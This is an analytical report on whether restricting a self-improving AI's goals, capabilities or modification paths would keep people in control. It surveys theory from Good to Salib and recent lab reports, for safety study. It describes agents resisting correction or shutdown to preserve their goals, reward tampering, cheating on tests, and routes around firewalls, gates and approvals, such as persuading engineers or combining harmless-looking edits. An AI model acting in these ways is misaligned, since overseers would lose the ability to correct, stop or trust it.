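# Constraining a self-improving AI in advance, and whether restricting its paths is control

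## What self-improvement is and what could be restricted

An AI system improves itself when it changes its own workings for the better or builds a better system to replace it. Theorists have discussed the prospect since the 1960s. By 2026 it is also partly an engineering practice, because AI companies use their current models for much of the work of building the next ones. A system's safeguards, such as values instilled in training, checks on its actions and limits on its access, consist largely of code and weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A system that can rewrite code and weights can also rewrite its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. People have therefore proposed restricting such a system before it starts improving itself. They disagree about which restrictions would last and whether a lasting restriction would amount to control.

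### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

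The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why this is recursive. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any they could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to the next machine. Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as humans, people or machines will soon extend it beyond the human level, and the extended AI will soon lead to AI far beyond that level. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The restrictions that people now propose are defeaters in this sense. An AI's aversion to building successors is disinclination,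 and a limit that people impose from outside is active prevention.

The restrictions would have to come early because each redesign could take less time than the one before. Suppose that each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to design the next, and that the next runs twice as fast. The first redesign takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the series well before infinity. Even so, in a process like this, most of the generations arrive in the last few months, when people have the least time to think about each.

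Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence of it does not overcome the case for scepticism. If Thorstad is right, people have more time, but the problem of restriction remains, because a slow chain of successors can lose a safeguard just as a fast one can.

### A partial loop and a closed one

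Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, weights, tools, memory or rules for learning. A system's successor is the one that replaces it, whether a modified version or a new build. Self-improvement is recursive when an improvement also makes the system better at making further improvements. A coding tool that learns its user's preferred formatting has modified and improved itself without getting better at self-improvement, while one that learns to write more efficient training code for AI models may well have become better at it.

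*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines "recursive self-improvement" differently, reserving the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group of AI safety specialists who found that they first had to settle what the phrase meant, including whether it applies if people still carry out some of the steps, only supply hardware, or only approve what the AI proposes.

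In a small experiment, Conitzer also asked an AI system, using only an ordinary user's access, to train the largest language model it could from scratch, with no guidance on method. It did the whole job from one prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, unsurprisingly given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Good's argument requires an AI that can build something better than itself, which is a stronger ability than carrying out the steps of building an AI.

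AI now does a large share of the work inside the companies. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

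A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. As Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI is dramatically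 accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, nonetheless reads it as showing that Anthropic has passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

All of this describes a partial loop, and a project that Anthropic reports shows what people still do in it. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They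 designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

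*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test result drives the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements. Nearly all the published work describes systems with a human on the loop. This offers limited reassurance, because outsiders see only the work that the leading companies choose to publish, and those companies are the most likely to be closer to a closed loop.

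Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded from open-ended self-refinement, and this distinction matters as much as whether a person is involved. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external standard, such as a set of tests it cannot alter. In open-ended self-refinement, it also changes the standard for what counts as better.

### Goals, capabilities and process

A coding agent that fixes bugs on request is a language model that repeatedly reads files and tool output and chooses an action, such as running a command, until some condition stops it. Chen and colleagues call everything around the model the harness, which includes its standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. The harness is text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness. Research systems that rewrite their own code already exist. Suppose a company lets its agent edit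 its harness, keeps each new version that fixes more bugs on a fixed set of tests, and later allows the agent to retrain the underlying model too.

A goal restriction limits what the agent aims at. The company might train the model to value working software and obedience to its maintainers, and require the same aims of every successor. The agent may become a far better programmer, but the company hopes that with those aims it will do no harm. An aim stored in the standing instructions is part of the harness and can be deleted with one edit, while an aim trained into the weights survives edits to the harness, though retraining may still alter it. The selection rule matters too, because a company that keeps whichever version fixes the most bugs will also keep one that has learned to recognise the tests and cheat on them, even if its instructions forbid cheating.

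A capability restriction limits what the agent can do. The company can cut its internet connection, cap its computing budget, or deny it access to the model's weights. It can also withdraw permission to edit the harness, which ends the self-improvement. Bad aims then matter less, because the agent lacks the means to act on them. Chalmers considers a version in which designers build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thinks this might be a useful first step but expects it to be unstable in the long run, because someone will eventually build systems with capacities like ours and then enhance them.

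A process restriction governs which changes the agent may make, in what order, and with whose approval. The company might let the agent edit its tools but never its tests, allow one change at a time, run each new version beside the old one for a week, and require an engineer's signature before any retraining.

Proposals often combine these restrictions. In what Chalmers calls a "cautious intelligence explosion", designers give the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before permitting the next. This uses a goal restriction to serve the purpose of a process restriction, a pause for inspection between generations. Chalmers thinks it might improve the odds but calls it "very far from foolproof".

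He divides constraints differently, into internal and external ones. Internal constraints concern the AI's structure, including its values and cognitive capacities. External constraints concern its relation to people, and his main example is a virtual world where an AI could live and even improve itself without being able to act on the real world. He concludes that a perfectly leakproof virtual world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe the system to get any use from it, and a superintelligence that could communicate with them would persuade them to let it out. He still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages. For the coding agent, never having learned how networks operate is an internal constraint and a firewall is an external one, although both restrict the same capability. The difference matters once the agent starts rewriting itself, because an internal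 constraint is part of what it rewrites, while an external one remains outside as long as the agent can't reach it through its permissions or its influence over people.

### Paths, gates and invariants

A path is a sequence of changes that leads from the present system to a later one. The reachable set contains the present system and every system that can be reached from it by a path made up entirely of permitted changes. (The "policy-reachable envelope" in some recent proposals is a boundary of this general kind.) Reachable sets grow quickly. If the coding agent may adopt or leave out each of 20 independent edits, the set has 2²⁰ members, just over a million, which is too many for people to inspect one at a time.

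A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, such as a person, a set of tests, a proof checker or another model. Anthropic runs one on its own codebase, where an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is an improvement, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the rest would still have passed. Because Claude now writes most of the code, the author and reviewer are usually versions of the same model and may share blind spots.

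An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every change, such as "a maintainer can shut the agent down within a minute". If the present agent has this property and every permitted change preserves it, then by induction every system reachable through those changes has it too, so nobody has to check each one.

The hard part is showing that every change preserves the property, because the effect of a change depends on earlier changes. Suppose one edit lets the agent save temporary files in the folder that holds its tests, and another makes the test program run every file in that folder. Together the two edits let the agent write its own tests, though neither does so alone. A gate that compares each edit only with the original agent would accept both.

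### When a restriction amounts to control

Control here means people's ability to decide where the process goes and to correct or stop it. A limit can exist without giving anyone that ability. Three tests help distinguish limits that give people control from those that don't. This report uses them to organize the dispute, and none of the works above proposes them as a set.

A restriction may not cover every route to the unwanted result. Suppose the company fears that its coding agent will run copies of itself on outside machines, so it uses a firewall to block the direct route. Even if the firewall works perfectly, copies could still get out through software that the agent writes and customers install on their own machines, or through a connection that an engineer opens because the agent gave a plausible reason.

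One test of a restriction is whether it survives the changes it governs. If a firewall's settings are stored in files that the agent maintains, the agent could delete them during an ordinary clean-up. A firewall on separate hardware with separate administrators is more likely to survive. The test is harder for goals to pass. Chalmers points out that even if every AI in a chain tries to pass on its values, creating or enhancing a system can have unforeseen consequences. An emergency might also require a powerful successor immediately, leaving no time to get its values right.

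One test of a restriction is whether it leaves people able to make choices and correct mistakes. If the agent's aims were locked so that no later edit by anyone could alter them, any mistake the company had made in specifying them would be permanent. Having an engineer approve each change has the opposite problem. She can formally refuse a change, but her refusal means little if changes arrive faster than she can read them or if she understands them only through the agent's own explanations. How bad this gets depends on how far self-improvement goes. Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome, the last of which is AI whose thinking people cannot follow at all.

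A mechanism that resists changes by the agent will also resist corrections by its maintainers, unless it can distinguish between the two. The usual way to do this is to require a person's authorisation, but an agent that can steal a password or persuade someone to use theirs can get that too.

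## The view that the right goals make free improvement safe

The most permissive proposal restricts only the first system's goals. If those goals are right, people can let the system improve without limit, because it will preserve them through every redesign. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the idea as programming an AI "to want what we want" before it improves beyond our ability to control it.

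Restricting a system through its goals is appealing because the restriction should get stronger as the system does. A more capable agent should be better at noticing that a planned change would corrupt its aims and at avoiding that change, whereas a firewall has to hold against a system that keeps getting cleverer.

### Why an agent would protect its own goals

An agent that can edit its own code can edit its goals, but it would need a reason to do so. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Self-improvement is one, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk based on the paper, he explains why goal preservation is another.

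The agent chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results against its goals. Changing its goals is also an action, so the agent scores that by its current goals too. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. A fault in its code, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. If the agent foresees this, it will refuse the change, because a future spent burning books is very bad by its current goals, even though it would be quite satisfied with that future after the change.

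Self-modification is delicate because a faster algorithm benefits the agent for the rest of its existence, but a slight accidental change to its goals does damage for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects agents to study themselves closely before they change anything, and to write out their goals explicitly so that later versions serve the same ones. Writing out the goals is risky because designers may, as he acknowledges, have left them implicit in some complicated algorithm. An agent that makes them explicit has to decide what they were, and every later version will protect that decision, whether or not the designers would have agreed with it.

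Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's goals are physically stored. If a goal refers to the agent's own stored goal (to keep a stored value at zero, say), the agent may best achieve it by changing what is stored. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might adopt a desire for revenge and let its opponents see it, because a credible threat deters attack. He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more troubling because several powerful competing systems would have this reason to change their values.

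The argument applies to any goal, including a bad or trivial one. Omohundro's chess-playing robot would protect its goal of winning at chess, and would also resist being unplugged, because it can't win games without power. He concludes that designers should focus on the goals. He considers trying to stop such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task", because an intelligent agent would try to find a way around any barrier.

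### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky approaches the same idea from the designer's side. He argues that a cautious designer of self-improving AI should assume that the AI will change how it thinks rapidly and on its own initiative, without human input. He compares this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, while a cautious revenue forecast assumes half of it. Friendliness, his word for behaviour that benefits people and doesn't harm them, has to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, worldview and philosophy. He rules out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run.

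A list of good rules is a small part of what Yudkowsky has in mind. Getting the AI to make particular decisions correctly, getting it to learn how to make them, and getting it to want to learn are three separate problems. He considers the third very important because he thinks the programmers will almost certainly make mistakes. An AI that wants to find out what its makers were trying to specify can treat an error in its goals as something to repair, while an AI that simply has the goals they wrote down will defend the error.

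Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, listed three requirements for building a friendly AI. Its designers must keep an invariant intact in a goal system that modifies itself, choose something worthwhile for the AI to do, and find a form of invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. He called the first "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and the last the hard part. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and it could keep that aim however many times it improved itself. Even the first requirement now looks harder than he thought because of the Löbian obstacle, a logical difficulty that a system faces when it tries to prove that a successor's reasoning is trustworthy.

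### How values would pass to successors

A successor built from scratch has no goals until its builder supplies some, so goal preservation has to work across generations as well as within one agent. Chalmers thinks this would happen naturally. If people value scientific progress, they have reason to build an AI that values it too. That AI then has the same reason to build successors that value it. Since each generation is more capable than the last, one can expect a great deal of scientific progress.

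An AI would pass terrible values to its successors in the same way. Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI whose main goal is to destroy the planet and which, until it succeeds, also aims to create ever more intelligent systems with the same goals. Successors would inherit omissions too. A system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence has no reason to keep people around, and Chalmers wouldn't expect them to survive in the long run. If it values people only as examples of conscious or intelligent life, their chances are unclear at best. Telling the AI to fulfil human values, whatever they are, could also go wrong, because the AI could fulfil them by changing them.

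Chalmers also questions whether a successor would keep the values it inherits. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being can value anything, while Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, a sufficiently intelligent successor may find its inherited values irrational and drop them. That might turn out well, since Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, but the people who chose the first values would no longer decide the outcome. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

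Present-day systems offer some discouraging evidence about inheritance. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of improving that agent. The experimenters contaminated the benchmark with tasks involving self-signed security certificates, which a careful program doesn't trust by default. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues also note that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safety even when the data are benign.

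Neither finding refutes Omohundro's argument, which concerns changes that an agent chooses after weighing them against its goals. In fine-tuning, people choose the changes, and the meta-agent was responding to benchmark results. But the findings do suggest that an agent's ability to modify itself doesn't ensure that it will preserve its goals. Someone has to build it to judge every change by its present goals.

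### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes what such an agent could look like if it acted only on proof. The design is theoretical and is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

The machine's initial software includes a program called a proof searcher. Its proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its entire initial code (including the searcher) and whatever the designers know about its environment. The axioms also state a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. The searcher systematically checks pairs of a proof and a program that would rewrite some of the machine's code. When it finds a valid proof that running the program would increase utility, the machine runs that program and continues with the rewritten code.

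The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including its methods for solving problems and its way of searching for proofs. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) even allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

Before adopting a change, the machine must prove that making it now is worth more than continuing to look for alternatives, which is a stricter test than beating the current code. Suppose the searcher finds a change that would make the machine 10% faster. A few more hours of searching might turn up one that makes it twice as fast, and adopting the small change now might get in the way of the large one. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because it has to pass this test. If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine can't get stuck on a minor improvement that blocks something better, as a process that accepts any improvement can.

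The same requirement applies to changes to the utility function, so the machine would have to prove that such a change increases utility as measured by the current function. No such proof will exist except in unusual cases like Omohundro's three exceptions, so the acceptance rule itself otherwise preserves the machine's goals.

This design relies entirely on the utility function to prevent harmful rewrites. Nobody approves changes, there is no list of forbidden changes, and the machine may remove even the searcher. Yet Schmidhuber describes the function as arbitrary and up to the user. Omohundro's chess robot shows how it can go wrong. The robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If the utility function is the number in that register, the best strategy is to run a small program that keeps increasing the number, without playing chess at all. A Gödel machine with that function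 could install such a program after validly proving that the change would increase its utility. Mistakes in the axioms about the environment would do similar harm, since the proof would then be about a world other than the real one. Requiring proof also means that the machine passes over good rewrites when it cannot prove that they are good.

### Three ways to value a change to oneself

Omohundro and Schmidhuber both assume an agent that scores the future by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares that agent with others that designers might build by mistake.

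At each step of their model, the agent acts and then receives a percept, or observation, from its environment. A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the expected scores of all future steps, discounting each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The total therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The model represents self-modification by giving each action two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of what it will be at the next step. It may choose a new policy (its rule for selecting actions) or a new utility function. The model lets the agent make essentially any modification at any step. This deliberately overstates what a real agent could do, so that a safety result will also cover agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

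The designer of such an agent must make two decisions about how it values its actions. The agent can score the future with its present utility function or the one it is about to adopt, and it can predict its future actions from its present policy or the one it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues examine three kinds of value function that result. In the table, E is the expected value, uₜ is the present utility function, uₜ₊₁ is the one the action selects, and V is the value of all later steps under either the present policy π or the newly selected policy πₜ₊₁.

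| Value function | Value of an action | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | Seeks it | The agent cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γV(π)] | Indifferent | The agent damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | Avoids harmful changes | The agent resists correction |

The worked example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility is the reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the agent's utility function with a function that always returns 1.

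Some invented numbers illustrate how the three agents differ. Let γ be 0.9, which makes the largest possible total 10. Suppose proper play earns 0.5 per step on average, while an agent with no interest in chess moves at random and earns 0.1. Suppose also that an agent can send the command along with an ordinary move. An agent that plays properly and never sends the command has an expected total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

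The hedonistic agent scores the future with the new function, under which every step is worth 1. Sending the command would therefore earn it the full 10, so it sends the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that returns 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. After the switch, chess no longer affects the agent's score. In the worst case, its only goal is to keep running with its new function intact, and people might find it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive arises when designers build an agent to optimise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train systems through rewards.

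The ignorant agent scores the future with its present function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It expects a score of 5 whether or not it sends the command, so it may do either. It would be just as indifferent to an action that happened to wreck its own circuits.

The realistic agent also keeps its present function, but it correctly predicts what its altered self would do. It would still earn 0.5 on this step, and its altered self would move at random from then on, so the total would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4. That is far less than 5, so the agent leaves the bug alone.

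Everitt and colleagues conclude from these cases that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" applies just to the value functions the paper covers, which are all the combinations of present or future utility with present or future policy. A quite different kind of value function might also make self-modification harmless.

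The "if" part is a theorem about realistic agents, proved by an induction much like the one for invariants. Suppose an optimal agent is considering a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept. Keeping the original policy does at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. The model's agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value and the agent won't choose it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each one after it.

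This theorem is the most exact statement of the hope that free improvement can be safe. The agent is neither forbidden to modify itself nor penalized for it, and it may replace itself with a faster program that behaves in essentially the same way. The theorem is also stronger than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Under the new theorem, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties.

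The guarantee is narrow, though. It applies only if the agent knows what each modification would do and starts with an exactly optimal policy, which rules out the bounded-rational agents that people can actually build. The theorem also protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so the realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Finally, the theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. A later version may behave badly in other situations, which could arise if an engineer overrode one of its moves.

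The largest assumption is that the first utility function is good. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the same function they use to measure its performance. They grant that protection against self-modification helps little if the function was bad to begin with.

### When nobody can state the first goals

Critics object that nobody can yet specify the right initial goals or check that a system has them. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Checking a system's goals is no easier, because during testing an agent that wants to help people may behave exactly like one that wants their approval. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI that tried to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed.

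His main reply is that the programmers can specify how to find the goals rather than the goals themselves. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters, Fred wants box B. Similarly, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend theories based on people's ideal preferences.

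The AI would then use its first method of working out people's wishes to find which method they would want it to use, and switch to that one. The programmers therefore wouldn't have to get the first method exactly right. If people's wishes turned out to be too inconsistent or unpredictable, a young AI of this kind would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

This addresses the demand for a perfect specification, because it makes more starting points acceptable. But the first method still has to be good enough to choose its own replacement and to recognise when it should stop. Yudkowsky also concedes that he doesn't know whether different acceptable starting points would converge on the same final definition of what people want or settle into different ones.

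Goal preservation also undermines another reply, that people can correct the goals later. Yudkowsky recalls recognising early on that a self-modifying agent with a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with it. Everitt and colleagues list the same problem among the defects of realistic agents. Suppose the chess agent's designers decide that it should sometimes let beginners win. The agent judges that change by its present utility function, and the change means fewer wins, so it has the same reason to resist as it had to leave the bug alone. A realistic agent with slightly wrong goals thus keeps them when it edits itself and resists anyone else's attempt to correct them, which leaves people with little control over it.

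Making the agent a learner doesn't automatically help. If each lesson replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop itself from learning, because each lesson threatens its current goals. A better design would keep one goal fixed, such as doing what people want, and let lessons change only the agent's beliefs about what that goal requires. The agent could then accept a correction as information. But the designers would still have to define what people want and what counts as evidence of it, and the agent would resist later corrections to those definitions.

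Chalmers suggests getting around the specification problem by starting from people. A detailed computer emulation of a human brain, or an enhanced human, would probably have much the same basic values as the person it came from. It would also inherit human failings, but we at least understand those. He thinks this route may not be the first to produce advanced AI. For other kinds of AI, he considers a proof of lasting friendliness ideal, but thinks it optimistic to expect anyone to reach advanced AI that way. Without such a proof, he would make as sure as possible that the first systems beyond human level share our values, then let those systems work out how best to pass them on.

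### Handing alignment research to the improving AI

The current version of the view makes that delegation explicit. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Conitzer reports that automating it is a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the leading AI companies. They reason that if self-improving AI outpaces human researchers, AI may have to do the research.

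Under this plan, the first system would have to be good at alignment research and honest about its results, but it would not need a complete account of human values. It could then align a successor that was better at the research, which would align the next. AI systems have already done some alignment research, as in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, but those agents had a score to aim for. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a successor has the right values.

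Conitzer considers fully automating alignment research "a contradiction in terms". In his view, once people have started the process and stepped away, the combined system of improving AI and automated researcher is either aligned with humanity or not. Building that system was the last alignment work that people did, and he doubts that they can do it well without even a clear picture of the scenarios they fear. He cites a 2026 paper on the subject by Bowkis and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

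He considers one possible exception, in which the automated researcher faithfully simulates human beings and consults them. This would arguably count as further human input, but nobody can do it today. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, which is the kind of model one would expect to find inside the AI that people had originally tried to align.

A defender can reply that the last piece of human work is smaller than the original task, because people can test a research assistant of roughly human ability more thoroughly than a superintelligence. That seems right, but any error they miss becomes part of the assistant whose job is to find errors, and a capable system has a reason to preserve its goals, including any errors in them.

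Conitzer would like people to stay involved, but he expects the speed of the process and the complexity of the judgments to make this hard. In the past two years, leading models have failed in ways he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. For example, reasoning models tend to "self-jailbreak", or get around their own safety training. If companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he thinks some automated alignment research is better than none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He has the impression that even its enthusiasts don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

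His charge of contradiction applies only to full automation. AI could do most of the research while people examined each new system before allowing it to build the next. Improvement would then no longer be free, because each generation would need human approval. Safety would depend on how well people judged each system as well as on the first system's goals.

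## The view that a capable AI would hold itself back

An AI that protects its goals might decide not to improve itself. The case for letting such an AI improve freely assumes that it can foresee how each change would affect its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that it usually couldn't, and that most AIs capable of self-improvement would therefore have good reason to avoid it. If he is right, people have less need to restrict self-improvement, because the AI would do much of the restricting itself.

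The standard expectation is that a capable AI would not hold itself back. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that it helps, but he thinks the extra intelligence may serve a different goal from the one the AI started with. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that it would act as if it were afraid.

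### The AI's own alignment problem

The usual argument that advanced AI threatens people has three premises: aligning an AI with its maker's goals is hard; any level of capability can go with any goals (the "orthogonality thesis"); and almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and protect itself (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Salib points out that the last two premises hold even when the maker is itself an AI. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector may dismantle the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on and resist being switched off. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, call this the successor alignment problem. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines it as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned with themselves.

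The economist Joshua Gans had already formalised the argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, a paperclip AI may refrain from developing more power because doing so would give it the same control problem that people have with AI. According to Salib, Gans had to assume that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve alignment. Salib tries to make the argument without either assumption.

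He still has to explain why an AI couldn't simply copy its goal into its successor. It can easily copy its objective function, the measure that training uses to reward it. But if that function counts only the paperclips a system makes itself, a successor with the same function would be a rival. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single counter, but they might still value different things, because a trained system doesn't necessarily value what its training measured. If the first AI earned its rewards by bending wire, it may have come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same counter might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would then consider the cast metal wasted, even though the paperclip count was rising faster.

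Salib supports this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest. An AI that wanted to pass on goals it had learned this way would have to find them among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do. Retraining itself instead of building a separate system wouldn't help, because the retrained AI would want to keep whatever goals it had acquired.

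### Six possible orders

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on when it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system with its present goals. It could gain them in six different orders.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
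| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

In every order he rates high, the AI can align a successor before it can see the danger, so it never has a reason to stop. The low rating for "see risk, align, improve" is harder to justify. Such an AI must solve alignment without first making itself smarter, which may take a long time, but the same is true of an AI that learns to align before it sees the risk. Once either AI can improve itself, it has no reason to hold back.

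Salib thinks an AI's abilities are unlikely to emerge in a dangerous order, because easier ones should generally appear first. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that same understanding and must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment should come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. He finds the same ranking among people: most can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

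He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AIs would then have similar abilities and face a similarly hard problem, which people might solve first.

Salib also argues that the dangerous orders in which AIs could gain these abilities would be less dangerous in any world where they were likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people should solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If AIs typically became able to align successors before they could see the risk, alignment would have to happen without deliberate effort, perhaps because capable minds converge on the same moral truths. It would be bad if successors instead automatically adopted their maker's values, whatever those were, but he can't think of a mechanism that would reliably produce this.

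All of this assumes that alignment is about as hard for an AI as for people. If an AI can align a successor with itself much more easily than people can align an AI with themselves, it may build one before people have solved their own alignment problem. His critics dispute this assumption in many of their replies.

### Improvements that leave the goals alone

When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, several commenters objected that an AI could become much more capable without redesigning its mind. It could run on faster processors, make copies of itself, or train narrow systems to do particular jobs.

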